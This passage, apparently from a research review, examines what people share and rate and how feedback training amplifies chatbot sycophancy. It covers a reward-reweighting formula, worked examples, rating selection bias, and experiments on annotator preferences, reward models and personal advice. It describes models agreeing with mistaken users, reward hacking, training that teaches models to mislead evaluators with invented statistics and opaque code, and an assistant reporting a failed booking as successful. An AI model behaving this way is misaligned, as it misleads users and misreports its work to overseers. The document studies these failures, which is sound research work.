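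In their first experiment, 226 psychology students played a newspaper editor's assistant. Each student read a randomly assigned version of an interview with a fire chief, who argued either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Five of the seven pieces of evidence in the interview supported the chief, so most students came to hold the belief the researchers had assigned them. The students then received an update with two pieces of evidence from another source. This evidence either supported or contradicted the interview, and was either new or repeated from it. Students rated how novel and how surprising each piece was, and chose which pieces to pass on to the editor.

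In the second experiment, 301 online workers did a similar task about whether an unnamed country should join the European Union. This time they made their choice before rating novelty and surprise, so the ratings could not influence the choice.

In both experiments, people passed on more of the update when it agreed with what they had read first (odds ratios of 1.50 and 1.44, where 1 means no effect), even though they found such evidence less surprising. In the second experiment, they also rated it as more valuable. Whether the evidence was new made no measurable difference to sharing (odds ratios of 0.99 and 0.91).

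These experiments didn't fairly test whether novelty changes what people share, because the participants didn't notice the novelty. They rated evidence they had never seen as no more novel than evidence they had read a few minutes earlier.

These results weaken the argument from surprise even more. People were most surprised by the information they shared least, and the more novel they considered evidence, the less surprising they tended to find it. Surprised replies to a false story are therefore poor evidence that the story was new to its readers, and poorer evidence that surprise made them share it. Defending the claim that novelty drives sharing requires measuring novelty directly.

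The task may partly explain the preference for agreeable evidence. Goebel and colleagues told participants to send the editor as much as was needed to understand the conclusion drawn from all the evidence, and supporting evidence does that better. The topics were also unfamiliar, and participants had no followers to impress. However, the researchers found a matching pattern on Twitter. In two separate samples of political tweets from neutral news outlets, users who retweeted liberal-leaning tweets were more liberal on average than those who retweeted conservative-leaning ones. Earlier tweets about an event also got more retweets than later ones, but Twitter's algorithm favours recent posts, so this may have little to do with readers' interest in news.

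### What people say about accuracy and what they share

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines taken from social media. Half were true and half were false, and half favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned participants to say either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would consider sharing it. The table gives the percentage-point difference in "yes" answers.

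| Comparison | Accurate? | Would share? |
|---|---|---|
| True minus false headlines | 55.9 | 5.9 |
| Politically agreeable minus disagreeable headlines | 10.1 | 19.3 |

Participants were good at recognizing false headlines but hardly used this ability when deciding what to share. One false headline reported the arrest of more than 500 migrants with suicide vests. Only 15.7% of Republicans rated it as accurate, but 51.1% would have considered sharing it.

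When Pennycook and colleagues asked people how important it is to share only accurate news, the most common answer was "extremely important". A separate sample of 401 people rated accuracy as more important for sharing than whether a post was surprising, funny, interesting or politically agreeable.

People might be confused about what is true, they might care less about accuracy than they admit, or they might care but not think about it while scrolling. To find out which, the researchers began by asking some participants to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. This reminded them of accuracy without telling them to do anything differently. Everyone then said how likely they would be to share 24 other headlines.

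In two experiments with 727 and 780 participants, the reminder made people less willing to share false headlines but did not change their willingness to share true ones. It made the gap in willingness to share true and false headlines 2.0 times as large in the first experiment and 2.4 times as large in the second. In a further experiment with 1,268 participants, asking some of them to rate how funny the opening headline was had no such effect, so the improvement came from thinking about accuracy and not merely from answering a question first.

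Another 710 people took part in an experiment in which some had to judge the accuracy of every headline immediately before deciding whether to share it. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that this question prevented about 51% of the sharing of false headlines, which they attribute to inattention. They attribute another 33% to confusion, because people believed the false headlines they shared, and the remaining 16% to a preference for sharing headlines even when people knew or suspected they were false. The figure for inattention may be too high, since people who have just marked a headline as false may be embarrassed to say they would share it.

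Reminders can only help with falsehoods that people recognize. In the earlier experiments, they reduced sharing most for the headlines that seemed least plausible. They would do little to reduce sharing of a well-written falsehood.

### How large the effect of a reminder is

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled all 20 experiments, including unpublished ones, that their group ran between 2017 and 2020 on reminding people to consider accuracy. The 26,863 participants rated their willingness to share headlines, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating for false headlines was 0.341 without a reminder and 0.309 with one, a reduction the researchers put at 10%. For true headlines the averages were 0.396 and 0.404, and the pooled analysis found no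 clear change.

Some descriptions of the effect sound impressive mainly because the gap between true and false headlines was very small to begin with. The gap in these averages is 0.396 − 0.341 = 0.055 without a reminder and 0.404 − 0.309 = 0.095 with one, an increase of more than 70%.

Researchers have disagreed about whether reminders to consider accuracy work for American conservatives. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, researchers from both sides planned a joint analysis of 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. Reminders improved Republicans' and conservatives' choices about what to share in all 70 versions of the analysis, although the effect of one kind of reminder, asking people to rate a single headline, depended on partisanship.

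Most of these experiments asked people what they would share, and the effects are smaller outside the laboratory. Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. On a randomly assigned day, each user got a message asking how accurate they thought one headline was. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources they shared rose by 4.8%, or by 2.1% if days without tweets are included.

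The largest test, reported in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024), was an experiment at Meta with 33 million Facebook users, some of whom saw reminders about accuracy in place of ordinary ads. Among users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the first reminder lowered the probability of sharing any in the following hour by 2.6%, from about 219 in 10,000 users to about 213. The number of other posts did not measurably change. The researchers found no measurable effect over the full three weeks, during which users saw about three reminders on average.

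In a second experiment, on Twitter, users saw about three reminders a day for at least eight days. Active users who had recently shared low-quality content became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to do so. Many people presumably scrolled past the ads in both experiments, so the effect of reading a reminder is probably larger than these figures.

The results of field trials like these can depend on the time window researchers choose. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran Twitter ads with a video about emotional manipulation and found no meaningful change in what people posted. But when they compared periods ranging from an hour to several days, some analyses produced significant effects in opposite directions. Probably only about 7.5% of the users they targeted had seen the ad, so these effects were most likely noise. Chance is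 a less likely explanation for the one-hour result that Lin and colleagues report, because it comes from far more users and is supported by a similar finding from Twitter.

### Engagement ranking and what users say they want

Researchers choose the headlines people react to in a laboratory, but on a real platform an algorithm chooses what people see, using their past reactions. In 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined which tweets this ranking favored.

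The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, without learning which list each came from. They rated the emotions each tweet's author expressed and those they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also rated how hostile the tweet was towards the author's political opponents and how it changed their view of each side. For every tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

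The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological ratings.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Sadness expressed, all tweets | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed, all tweets | +0.23 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards the political out-group | +0.24 |
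| Reader's view of the political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The algorithm favoured anger far more than sadness, which fits the arousal account better than the Upworthy results do. But anxiety is also high in arousal, and the algorithm favoured it no more than sadness. Readers were barely more satisfied with the algorithm's choices overall, and they liked its political choices less than the chronological ones, even though Twitter's own A/B tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm.

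The comparison shows what the algorithm selected, but it does not isolate the effect of anger on engagement, because the researchers did not vary the anger of any tweet. Unlike the chronological feed, the algorithm's feed also included tweets from accounts that users did not follow. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), an independent study of volunteers who used Twitter on a desktop computer, compared the tweets the algorithm displayed from followed accounts with everything those accounts had published. Even within this set, the algorithm favoured toxic and emotional tweets.

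Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from each user's stated preferences. They scored every tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of roughly 20 tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less hostility between political groups than the algorithm's feed.

The feed based on users' stated preferences was calmer, but it also favoured their own political side. Hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The stated-preference feed did not measurably improve users' view of their opponents compared with the algorithm's feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly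 reduced hostility without showing users more of their own side.

The experiment chose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already picked for engagement, so it can't show what a full platform would look like under this rule. That pool may have had no civil tweets from political opponents. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Ranking the features by causal evidence

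Accuracy has the strongest causal evidence of the four features. Researchers have randomized reminders about accuracy in dozens of experiments, including two very large field trials. The results mostly agree that accuracy has little influence on sharing by default, and that a reminder slightly increases that influence as long as people can recognize what is false.

The evidence that negative wording affects clicks is better than the evidence for an effect of arousal in general. The Upworthy tests, which are large and randomized, contradict the arousal account for clicks, while the outrage experiment supports it for sharing.

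Moral language ranks third because no experiment here separates its effect from the effects of a message's subject and emotion. People share outrageous headlines more, but those headlines are both angry and moral. On Upworthy, headlines with moral words got fewer clicks.

Novelty has the weakest support, since participants in the only experiments that varied it did not notice the difference. Belief consistency often gets less attention but has better support. Goebel and colleagues assigned it at random in two experiments, and when Pennycook and colleagues asked people what they would share, political agreement affected their answers more than truth did.

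## From public sharing to private rating: the theory and its predictions

People tend to share articles and posts that agree with them or outrage them, and they give little weight to accuracy unless something reminds them of it. A chatbot trained on its users' reactions might learn to produce the same kind of content. Whether it does depends on how training turns small differences in those reactions into different answers, and on whether people rate answers in private the way they share articles in public.

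### From reward to behaviour

Engineers who use reinforcement learning with a drift penalty try to maximise the average, over the chatbot's answers to a prompt, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

the reward for an answer minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the reference model.

Suppose that this penalised reward is higher for answer A than for answer B. Moving a little probability from B to A then raises the average, but it also makes A's penalty larger and B's smaller. The gains stop only when the penalised reward is the same number, c, for every answer. Setting the expression equal to c and solving for the new probability gives

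π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They point out that without the penalty, the best solution would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. The formula does not depend on where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it for both human preferences and automatic checks of correctness.

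Now take any feature of an answer, such as whether it agrees with the user, and let f be 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the trained model the average of f is the average of f · exp(r/β) / Z over the reference model's answers. Subtracting the original average leaves a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

change in f = Cov(f, exp(r/β)) / Z ≈ Cov(f, r) / β.

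The approximation replaces exp(r/β) with 1 + r/β, so it holds when rewards differ little compared with β. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove both forms and use them to explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more sycophantic. (They define β the other way up, so a larger β in their paper means a weaker penalty.) If a share p of the answers has the feature, the covariance Cov(f, r) equals

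p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the answers have the feature and zero when all or none do. If a model never flatters anyone, users can't select for flattery, however much they would enjoy it. Similarly, if a model is sure of a fact and states it whatever the user believes, users can't select for answers that agree with their mistaken beliefs about it.

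A feature can become more common even if it isn't what satisfies users. Suppose that programmers reward only working code, that half of a model's answers work, and that 40% of the working answers but only 20% of the broken ones open with a compliment. At the start, 30% of all answers open with a compliment. As training pushes the share of working answers towards 100%, the share with compliments rises towards 40%, but no further. However, a reward model trained on the same data may score compliments themselves more highly because they are correlated with working code. The share of answers with compliments can then rise past 40%.

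Biologists use the same mathematics for natural selection. In the Price equation, the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with fitness plus a term for changes during copying. *The Price equation program* (2018) sets out the general form, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the equation for AI systems that design their successors. In a chatbot, the copying term would cover habits that spread from prompts where users rewarded them to prompts where nobody did.

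A large shift can go in the opposite direction from a small one. Suppose correcting answers get a reward of 1 and agreeing answers get 0, except for one in a hundred that gets 10. Agreeing answers score lower on average (0.1 against 1), and with β = 10 training makes them rarer. With β = 1, the rare answer's factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and agreement rises from 30% of answers to 97%. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind. It also illustrates reward hacking, since almost all the new agreement comes from one unusual kind of answer that scores very well.

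### A worked example

Suppose users send a chatbot prompts in which they are mistaken about something. At first, 30% of the chatbot's answers agree with the user and 70% correct the mistake. Users give a thumbs-up to 3% of the agreeing answers and 2% of the correcting ones. These figures are invented, but the overall thumbs-up rate is realistic. Members of the public liked 3.4% to 4.0% of the messages from a Meta chatbot described in *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

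The company collects 10,000 answers, keeps those with a thumbs-up, and trains the next version to imitate them. It then repeats the process with the new version.

| Round | Agreeing answers | Their thumbs-ups | Correcting answers | Their thumbs-ups | Agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 90 | 7,000 | 140 | 39% |
| 2 | 3,913 | 117 | 6,087 | 122 | 49% |
| 3 | 4,909 | 147 | 5,091 | 102 | 59% |

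In the first round, answers that correct the user get more thumbs-ups in total, but agreement still rises because the increase depends on the rate of thumbs-ups per answer. Each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 3/2, so after ten rounds the chatbot would agree with 96% of mistaken users.

The same thing happens with the drift penalty. If the reward is the chance of a thumbs-up and β is 0.025, one training run multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.01/0.025), or about 1.5, which raises agreement from 30% to 39%. The covariance formula gives an increase of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.01 / 0.025 = 0.084, which raises it to 38%. If the engineers always measure drift from the original model, agreement stays at 39% in further runs with the same rewards. If they use each new version as the next reference, the increases accumulate as in the table.

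Best-of-N sampling can favor agreement much more strongly. Suppose a reward model has learned the two rates exactly and scores every agreeing answer 0.03 and every correcting one 0.02. With four answers to choose from, an agreeing one wins whenever there is at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gap. Real reward models also respond to many other things, so an agreeing answer would not always win.

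The direction of change in the example is a more reliable guide to real training than the number of rounds. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) shows that REINFORCE, the most basic reinforcement learning method, does aim at answers reweighted by their rewards, as long as no reward is negative. REINFORCE also weights each prompt by its average reward, so a prompt that attracts ten times as many thumbs-ups has ten times the influence on the model, and training on it may also change the answers to other prompts. But a single update moves the model only part of the way towards the target. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) also describes smooth equations in which each answer's share grows with its advantage over the average as a simplification of what standard updates do.

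Shapira and colleagues tested whether the formula predicts the direction in which agreement changes. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This supports the formula, but the test did not measure how often live feedback favours agreement.

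### The people who rate

In the example, at least 97% of users leave no rating. Suppose that only 5% of users ever rate answers, and that 60% of them would approve of an agreeing answer and 40% of a correcting one, which gives the rates of 3% and 2%. Suppose also that the other 95% would all rather be corrected. Then 97% of all users approve of the correction and 3% of the agreement, yet the share of agreeing answers still rises to 39%, 49% and 59% in successive rounds. If everyone had rated, it would have fallen to about 1% after the first round.

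People who leave ratings are unusual. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* draws on more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and finds that very high and very low scores are so common mainly because customers with extreme experiences are more likely to write a review. Similarly, a user who is mildly satisfied with a correct tax figure probably won't rate the answer.

The bias can be large. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive although an estimated 83% of answers were satisfactory. That estimate comes from their own correction method, so it is weak evidence for the gap's exact size. In a simulation where they knew the true quality, they made dissatisfied users up to 30 times as likely to respond, and the raw ratings were off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method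 was off by 4 to 13 points, but only after they supplied rough information about how readily users press each button. Without it, the versions they tried were off by 22 to 33 points. Ratings alone can't determine answer quality, because good answers rated by users who are slow to praise can produce the same counts as poor answers rated by users who praise easily.

In other records, positive ratings outnumber negative ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 76% of thumbs ratings on Anthropic's chatbot Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73% in November, but cautions that the people who leave them are a self-selected group. BlenderBot 3's users pressed like slightly more often than dislike. Liu and colleagues, however, found that feedback in users' written replies was mostly complaints. Companies that learn from buttons may therefore hear from different users than companies that learn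 from follow-up messages, or from the same users in different moods.

Self-selection can distort training when the answer itself affects who responds. A user told they were right may press thumbs-up out of pleasure, while a user told they were wrong may leave to fix the mistake without rating the answer, even though it helped them more. If satisfied users all became half as likely to press the button, whatever the answer, every reward would halve and the ranking of the answers would stay the same.

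### How far a rating resembles a share

A post's share count depends on how many people the platform showed it to, which complicates research on sharing. A chatbot's answer goes to the person who asked, so the rate of thumbs-ups per answer is closer to a measure of what people like.

Sharing and rating also have different purposes. People share partly for other people and partly to be seen sharing. *Message self and social relevance increases intentions to share content* (2022) tests the idea that people value sharing more when a message seems relevant to themselves and to people they know. Someone rating an answer about their own rash or marriage need not think about anyone else. This suggests that features which spread because they suit an audience or make the sharer look good should matter less in ratings.

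*Broadcasting and Narrowcasting* (Barasch and Berger, 2014) compared what people share with a group and what they share with one person. In the first experiment, 192 participants wrote an e-mail about an imaginary day with five flattering and five unflattering events. Those writing to a group mentioned fewer of the unflattering events (1.95 on average, against 2.34 for those writing to one friend) and played them down more. In another experiment, participants heard about an unadvertised suit sale and estimated a 77% chance that they would tell one person about it, against 61% for a group. In a further experiment, groups and single listeners got equally useful material when participants first wrote down the recipients' names. Barasch and Berger conclude that having a single listener draws people's attention away from themselves.

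A private rating may resemble a broadcast more than it seems to. Barasch and Berger also had some students write about a restaurant visit for nobody in particular. Negative emotion words made up 0.49% of what these students wrote, about the same as for students writing for a group (0.52%) and far less than for those writing for one person (1.44%). Students without an audience presented themselves much as they would to a group, and Barasch and Berger take this to be the default.

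So it matters whether users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down feel that someone is listening. Meta's users often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, which seems more like a message to a partner than a note to oneself. However, the restaurant experiment measured what people wrote, which is different from approving of what someone else wrote.

If people express moral outrage to look good, we would expect it to fade in private. Jordan and Rand (2019) tested this in *Signaling when no one is watching*, with seven anonymous online experiments and 8,440 people. One player had 30 cents and could give half to another. A third player then rated, from 0 to 100, how outraged they were at a player who had kept everything. Some of these judges could also share money in a separate game, which is a better way to look trustworthy than condemning somebody. Judges without that chance reported more outrage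 (an average of 35.2, compared with 30.2), although no one could trace the rating to them or reward them for it.

Jordan and Rand argue that people behave by default as if their reputation were at stake, because checking whether it is takes effort. In four experiments on punishment, one of which also measured outrage, 6,076 participants were more willing to pay to punish selfishness when they could not share money. If they are right, part of what makes outrage popular on social media will carry over into private ratings. But the effect is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the experiments varied whether participants could share money, not whether they had an audience. The results weaken the case for a difference between public and private reactions, but they don't show that the two are alike.

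A change at X, formerly Twitter, comes closer to a direct comparison. From 12 June 2024, only a post's author could see who had liked it. In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) followed 153,704 posts from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after. If people had been holding back for fear of being seen, likes should have risen for politicians, extremists and sex workers compared with actors, singers and gamers. The estimated difference was 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.3% to 4.4%. Reposts stayed public, and likes did not rise relative to reposts of the same accounts' posts either.

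In a survey, 203 users said they would be more willing to like posts on controversial subjects in private, by 3 to 5 points out of 100. Nearly half first heard of the change from the survey, which may explain part of the null result. Four weeks is also a short time for habits to change, and authors could still see who liked their posts. Even so, making a reaction private seems to change it less than the theory of reputation suggests.

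The subject of an answer probably matters more than who is watching. A news article usually blames a stranger, but a chatbot's answer can blame or defend the person who will rate it. That person also wrote the question, and often included their own view in it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback is more sycophantic when the rater wrote the question, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, whereas an independent annotator may not share the mistake. They have not tested this. The rater also bears the consequences of bad advice, which a person who shares an article rarely does, and so has a reason to care about accuracy if they can judge it.

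### Five predictions

The predictions below concern differences between answers to the same prompt, because those are the differences that training can select.

1. **Agreement will earn more approval than novelty.** In the experiments by Goebel and colleagues, people passed on evidence that fitted what they believed, and users who rate answers to their own questions have even more reason to favour it. The rival view is that people consult a chatbot because they lack something, so they will reward whatever they did not know. It has some support, since Goebel and colleagues cite research in which people passed on antismoking messages more often when the arguments were new. A fair test would vary agreement and new information separately and check that readers notice what is new. The prediction fails if new information raises ratings as much as agreement does.

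2. **Warmth will earn more approval than anger.** Anger helps a person take a stand in front of others, and a rating has no such audience. On the arousal account anger should still win, because it moves people to act and pressing a button is an action. Jordan and Rand's results give that account some help, since outrage survived in private. The comparison has to hold agreement constant: an answer that rages at a user's landlord also takes the user's side. If angry answers then get more thumbs-ups than equally supportive warm ones, the prediction is wrong.

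3. **Moral language will help when it sides with the user and hurt when it is aimed at the user.** "What your sister did was shameful" should raise ratings, and "what you did was shameful" should lower them. There are two rivals. Moral words may attract approval whatever their target, as a simple reading of the retweet studies would imply, or they may put people off in general, as they seemed to do in Upworthy's headlines. Either rival wins if changing the target, with the strength of the language held fixed, makes no difference to the ratings.

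4. **Ratings will reward accuracy only where users can check it.** A programmer can run the code, but a patient can't easily verify a drug interaction. If raters can't tell a true answer from a false one, accuracy has no covariance with reward of its own, and confidence or agreement will decide. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list this blindness among the reasons why user feedback goes wrong, along with a liking for validation and a focus on the short term. Their example is an assistant that reports a successful booking when the booking has failed out of the user's sight. A more hopeful view is that users have enough knowledge of their own affairs to sense a bad answer even when they can't prove it. That view gains if ratings separate true from false answers equally well on questions that users can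 check and questions that they can't. If accuracy makes no difference even to a programmer who has just run the code, both views are wrong.

5. **Ratings and engagement signals will pull apart at the end of a conversation.** An answer that settles the matter invites a thumbs-up and a departure. The same answer with a teasing question at the end invites another message, but gives the user less reason to feel finished. Meta's engineers saw part of this when users skipped the thumbs-up on clarifying questions and gave it to the answer that followed. On the rival view both signals reflect how much people like the chatbot, so they rise and fall together, and the link between hearts and return visits at Meta fits that view. A company could decide between them by adding the closing question at random to answers that are otherwise complete. If thumbs-ups and further messages both increase, the rival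 is right. If messages increase while thumbs-ups fall, the choice of signal determines whether training teaches the chatbot to finish or to keep talking.

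## How people judge chatbot answers in experiments

In an experiment, researchers decide how two chatbot answers differ, then ask people to rate them, choose between them or say whether they would use the chatbot again. This is much closer to live feedback than counting shares. But researchers pay participants to rate answers, so nearly all of them do, while in a real product only a small and unusual group of users does. Most of the experiments concern sycophancy, so they mainly test the prediction that people approve of answers that agree with them.

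### Agreement and truth in annotators' choices

The older evidence comes from paid annotators. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which Anthropic had recorded which of two answers an annotator preferred. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. They then fitted the model

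P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)).

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they do not differ. Each α is the weight that annotators appear to give that feature. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer annotators chose. Truthfulness also made them more likely to choose an answer. Each feature changed the probability by at most about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.24. An answer with two features of that weight would be chosen over an answer with neither 62% of the time. If one answer agreed with the user and the other was more truthful, equal weights would cancel out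 and annotators would choose each half the time. The two features compete only when the user is wrong, because when the user is right, an answer can both agree with them and be truthful.

The analysis relied on GPT-4's judgments of whether answers looked truthful, which could be wrong. It also didn't vary the features at random, so answers that agreed with the user may have had other appealing qualities that the 23 features didn't cover.

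Sites where the public votes on answers have a similar problem. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's operators rank models by these votes, but they also publish rankings that correct for style. The correction adds a term to the model that turns votes into scores:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−[s_A − s_B + γ(x_A − x_B)]).

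Here, s is a model's strength, x is a feature such as an answer's length or its number of headings and lists, and γ is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. Suppose, hypothetically, that the longer answer wins 60% of votes between equally strong models, and that a model that always writes the longer answer wins 64%. Correcting for length lowers its win rate to 54%, because most of its lead comes from length. The operators later extended the correction to emotional tone.

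Voters may like long answers because they explain more, in which case the correction discounts some real quality along with the padding. It also changes only the ranking, so a company that trains a reward model on the raw votes still rewards length and tone to the extent that they influenced those votes.

### What selection by a reward model did to sycophancy

Training a model on the choices of annotators who like agreement doesn't necessarily make it more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The reward model had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The researchers drew 32 answers to each prompt from an earlier model and applied best-of-N sampling with increasing N.

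"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" measured several kinds of sycophancy, including giving a wrong answer because the user had suggested it and repeating a user's mistake, such as discussing a John Donne poem as if Sylvia Plath had written it. Best-of-N sampling reduced both. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more flattering feedback on arguments they liked.

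The same reward model thus reduced one kind of sycophancy under one method and increased it under another. The starting models and the prompts also differed, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible. Some of the sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed to it.

Comparing two versions of the reward model gives clearer evidence that it partly caused the sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues made the second version by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of every conversation it scored. Best-of-N sampling with the original version consistently led to more sycophantic answers than with the second. The original reward model could distinguish more truthful answers, but it didn't favour them strongly enough unless the user had asked for them.

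### Convincing wrong answers

Whether raters prefer a true answer depends on how well it is explained. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of answer: a brief correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. For each persuasive answer, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the highest-scoring one.

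The Claude 2 reward model scored the persuasive agreement above the brief correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time. Five annotators judged each pair without internet access. They also tended to choose the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

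These annotators did not hold the misconceptions, so the experiment probably overstates how often live feedback would favour the truth. But it also used the most persuasive falsehoods the researchers could produce, and an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are often less polished.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on approval can itself make falsehoods more convincing. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether the model's answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to check it, during which they could write tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

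The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one learned from earlier human evaluations of answers and arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests that evaluators had written in a pilot study. The table shows the change in how often evaluators judged the trained model to be correct, and how often they accepted wrong answers before and after training.

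| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier evaluations | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased the share of correct answers in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so evaluators were not facing harder questions after training. They also spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and still made more mistakes, so less effort doesn't explain the mistakes either.

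The trained reading model made up statistics that sounded authoritative, and it argued consistently for one answer, while the original model had sometimes argued for one and then the other. Evaluators found the programming model's tangled code hard to read, so they had to rely on a few tests of their own, which incorrect programs often passed.

These results complicate the prediction that ratings will reward accuracy where users can check it. The students could run the code, and their approval tracked correctness with a correlation of 0.49 (1 would be perfect). But training still led the model to produce faults that their checks missed. Being able to check an answer protects users only to the extent that they check it. In daily use, a programmer may also discover a fault weeks after giving the code a thumbs-up.

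Evaluators in this experiment judged whether answers were correct rather than which ones they liked, so the results concern honest mistakes more than flattery. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained comparison models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning itself did not cause the problem.

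### Advice about one's own conflicts

Personal advice can't be checked against an answer key, and users have a personal interest in hearing that they behaved well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such advice with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged that the person asking was in the wrong. Each participant read one reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict of their own and exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

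Participants did not see the alternative reply, so their ratings are more like a thumbs-up in an ordinary chat than an annotator's choice between two answers. The table gives the estimated effect of an endorsing reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author also varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
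|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Believes they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

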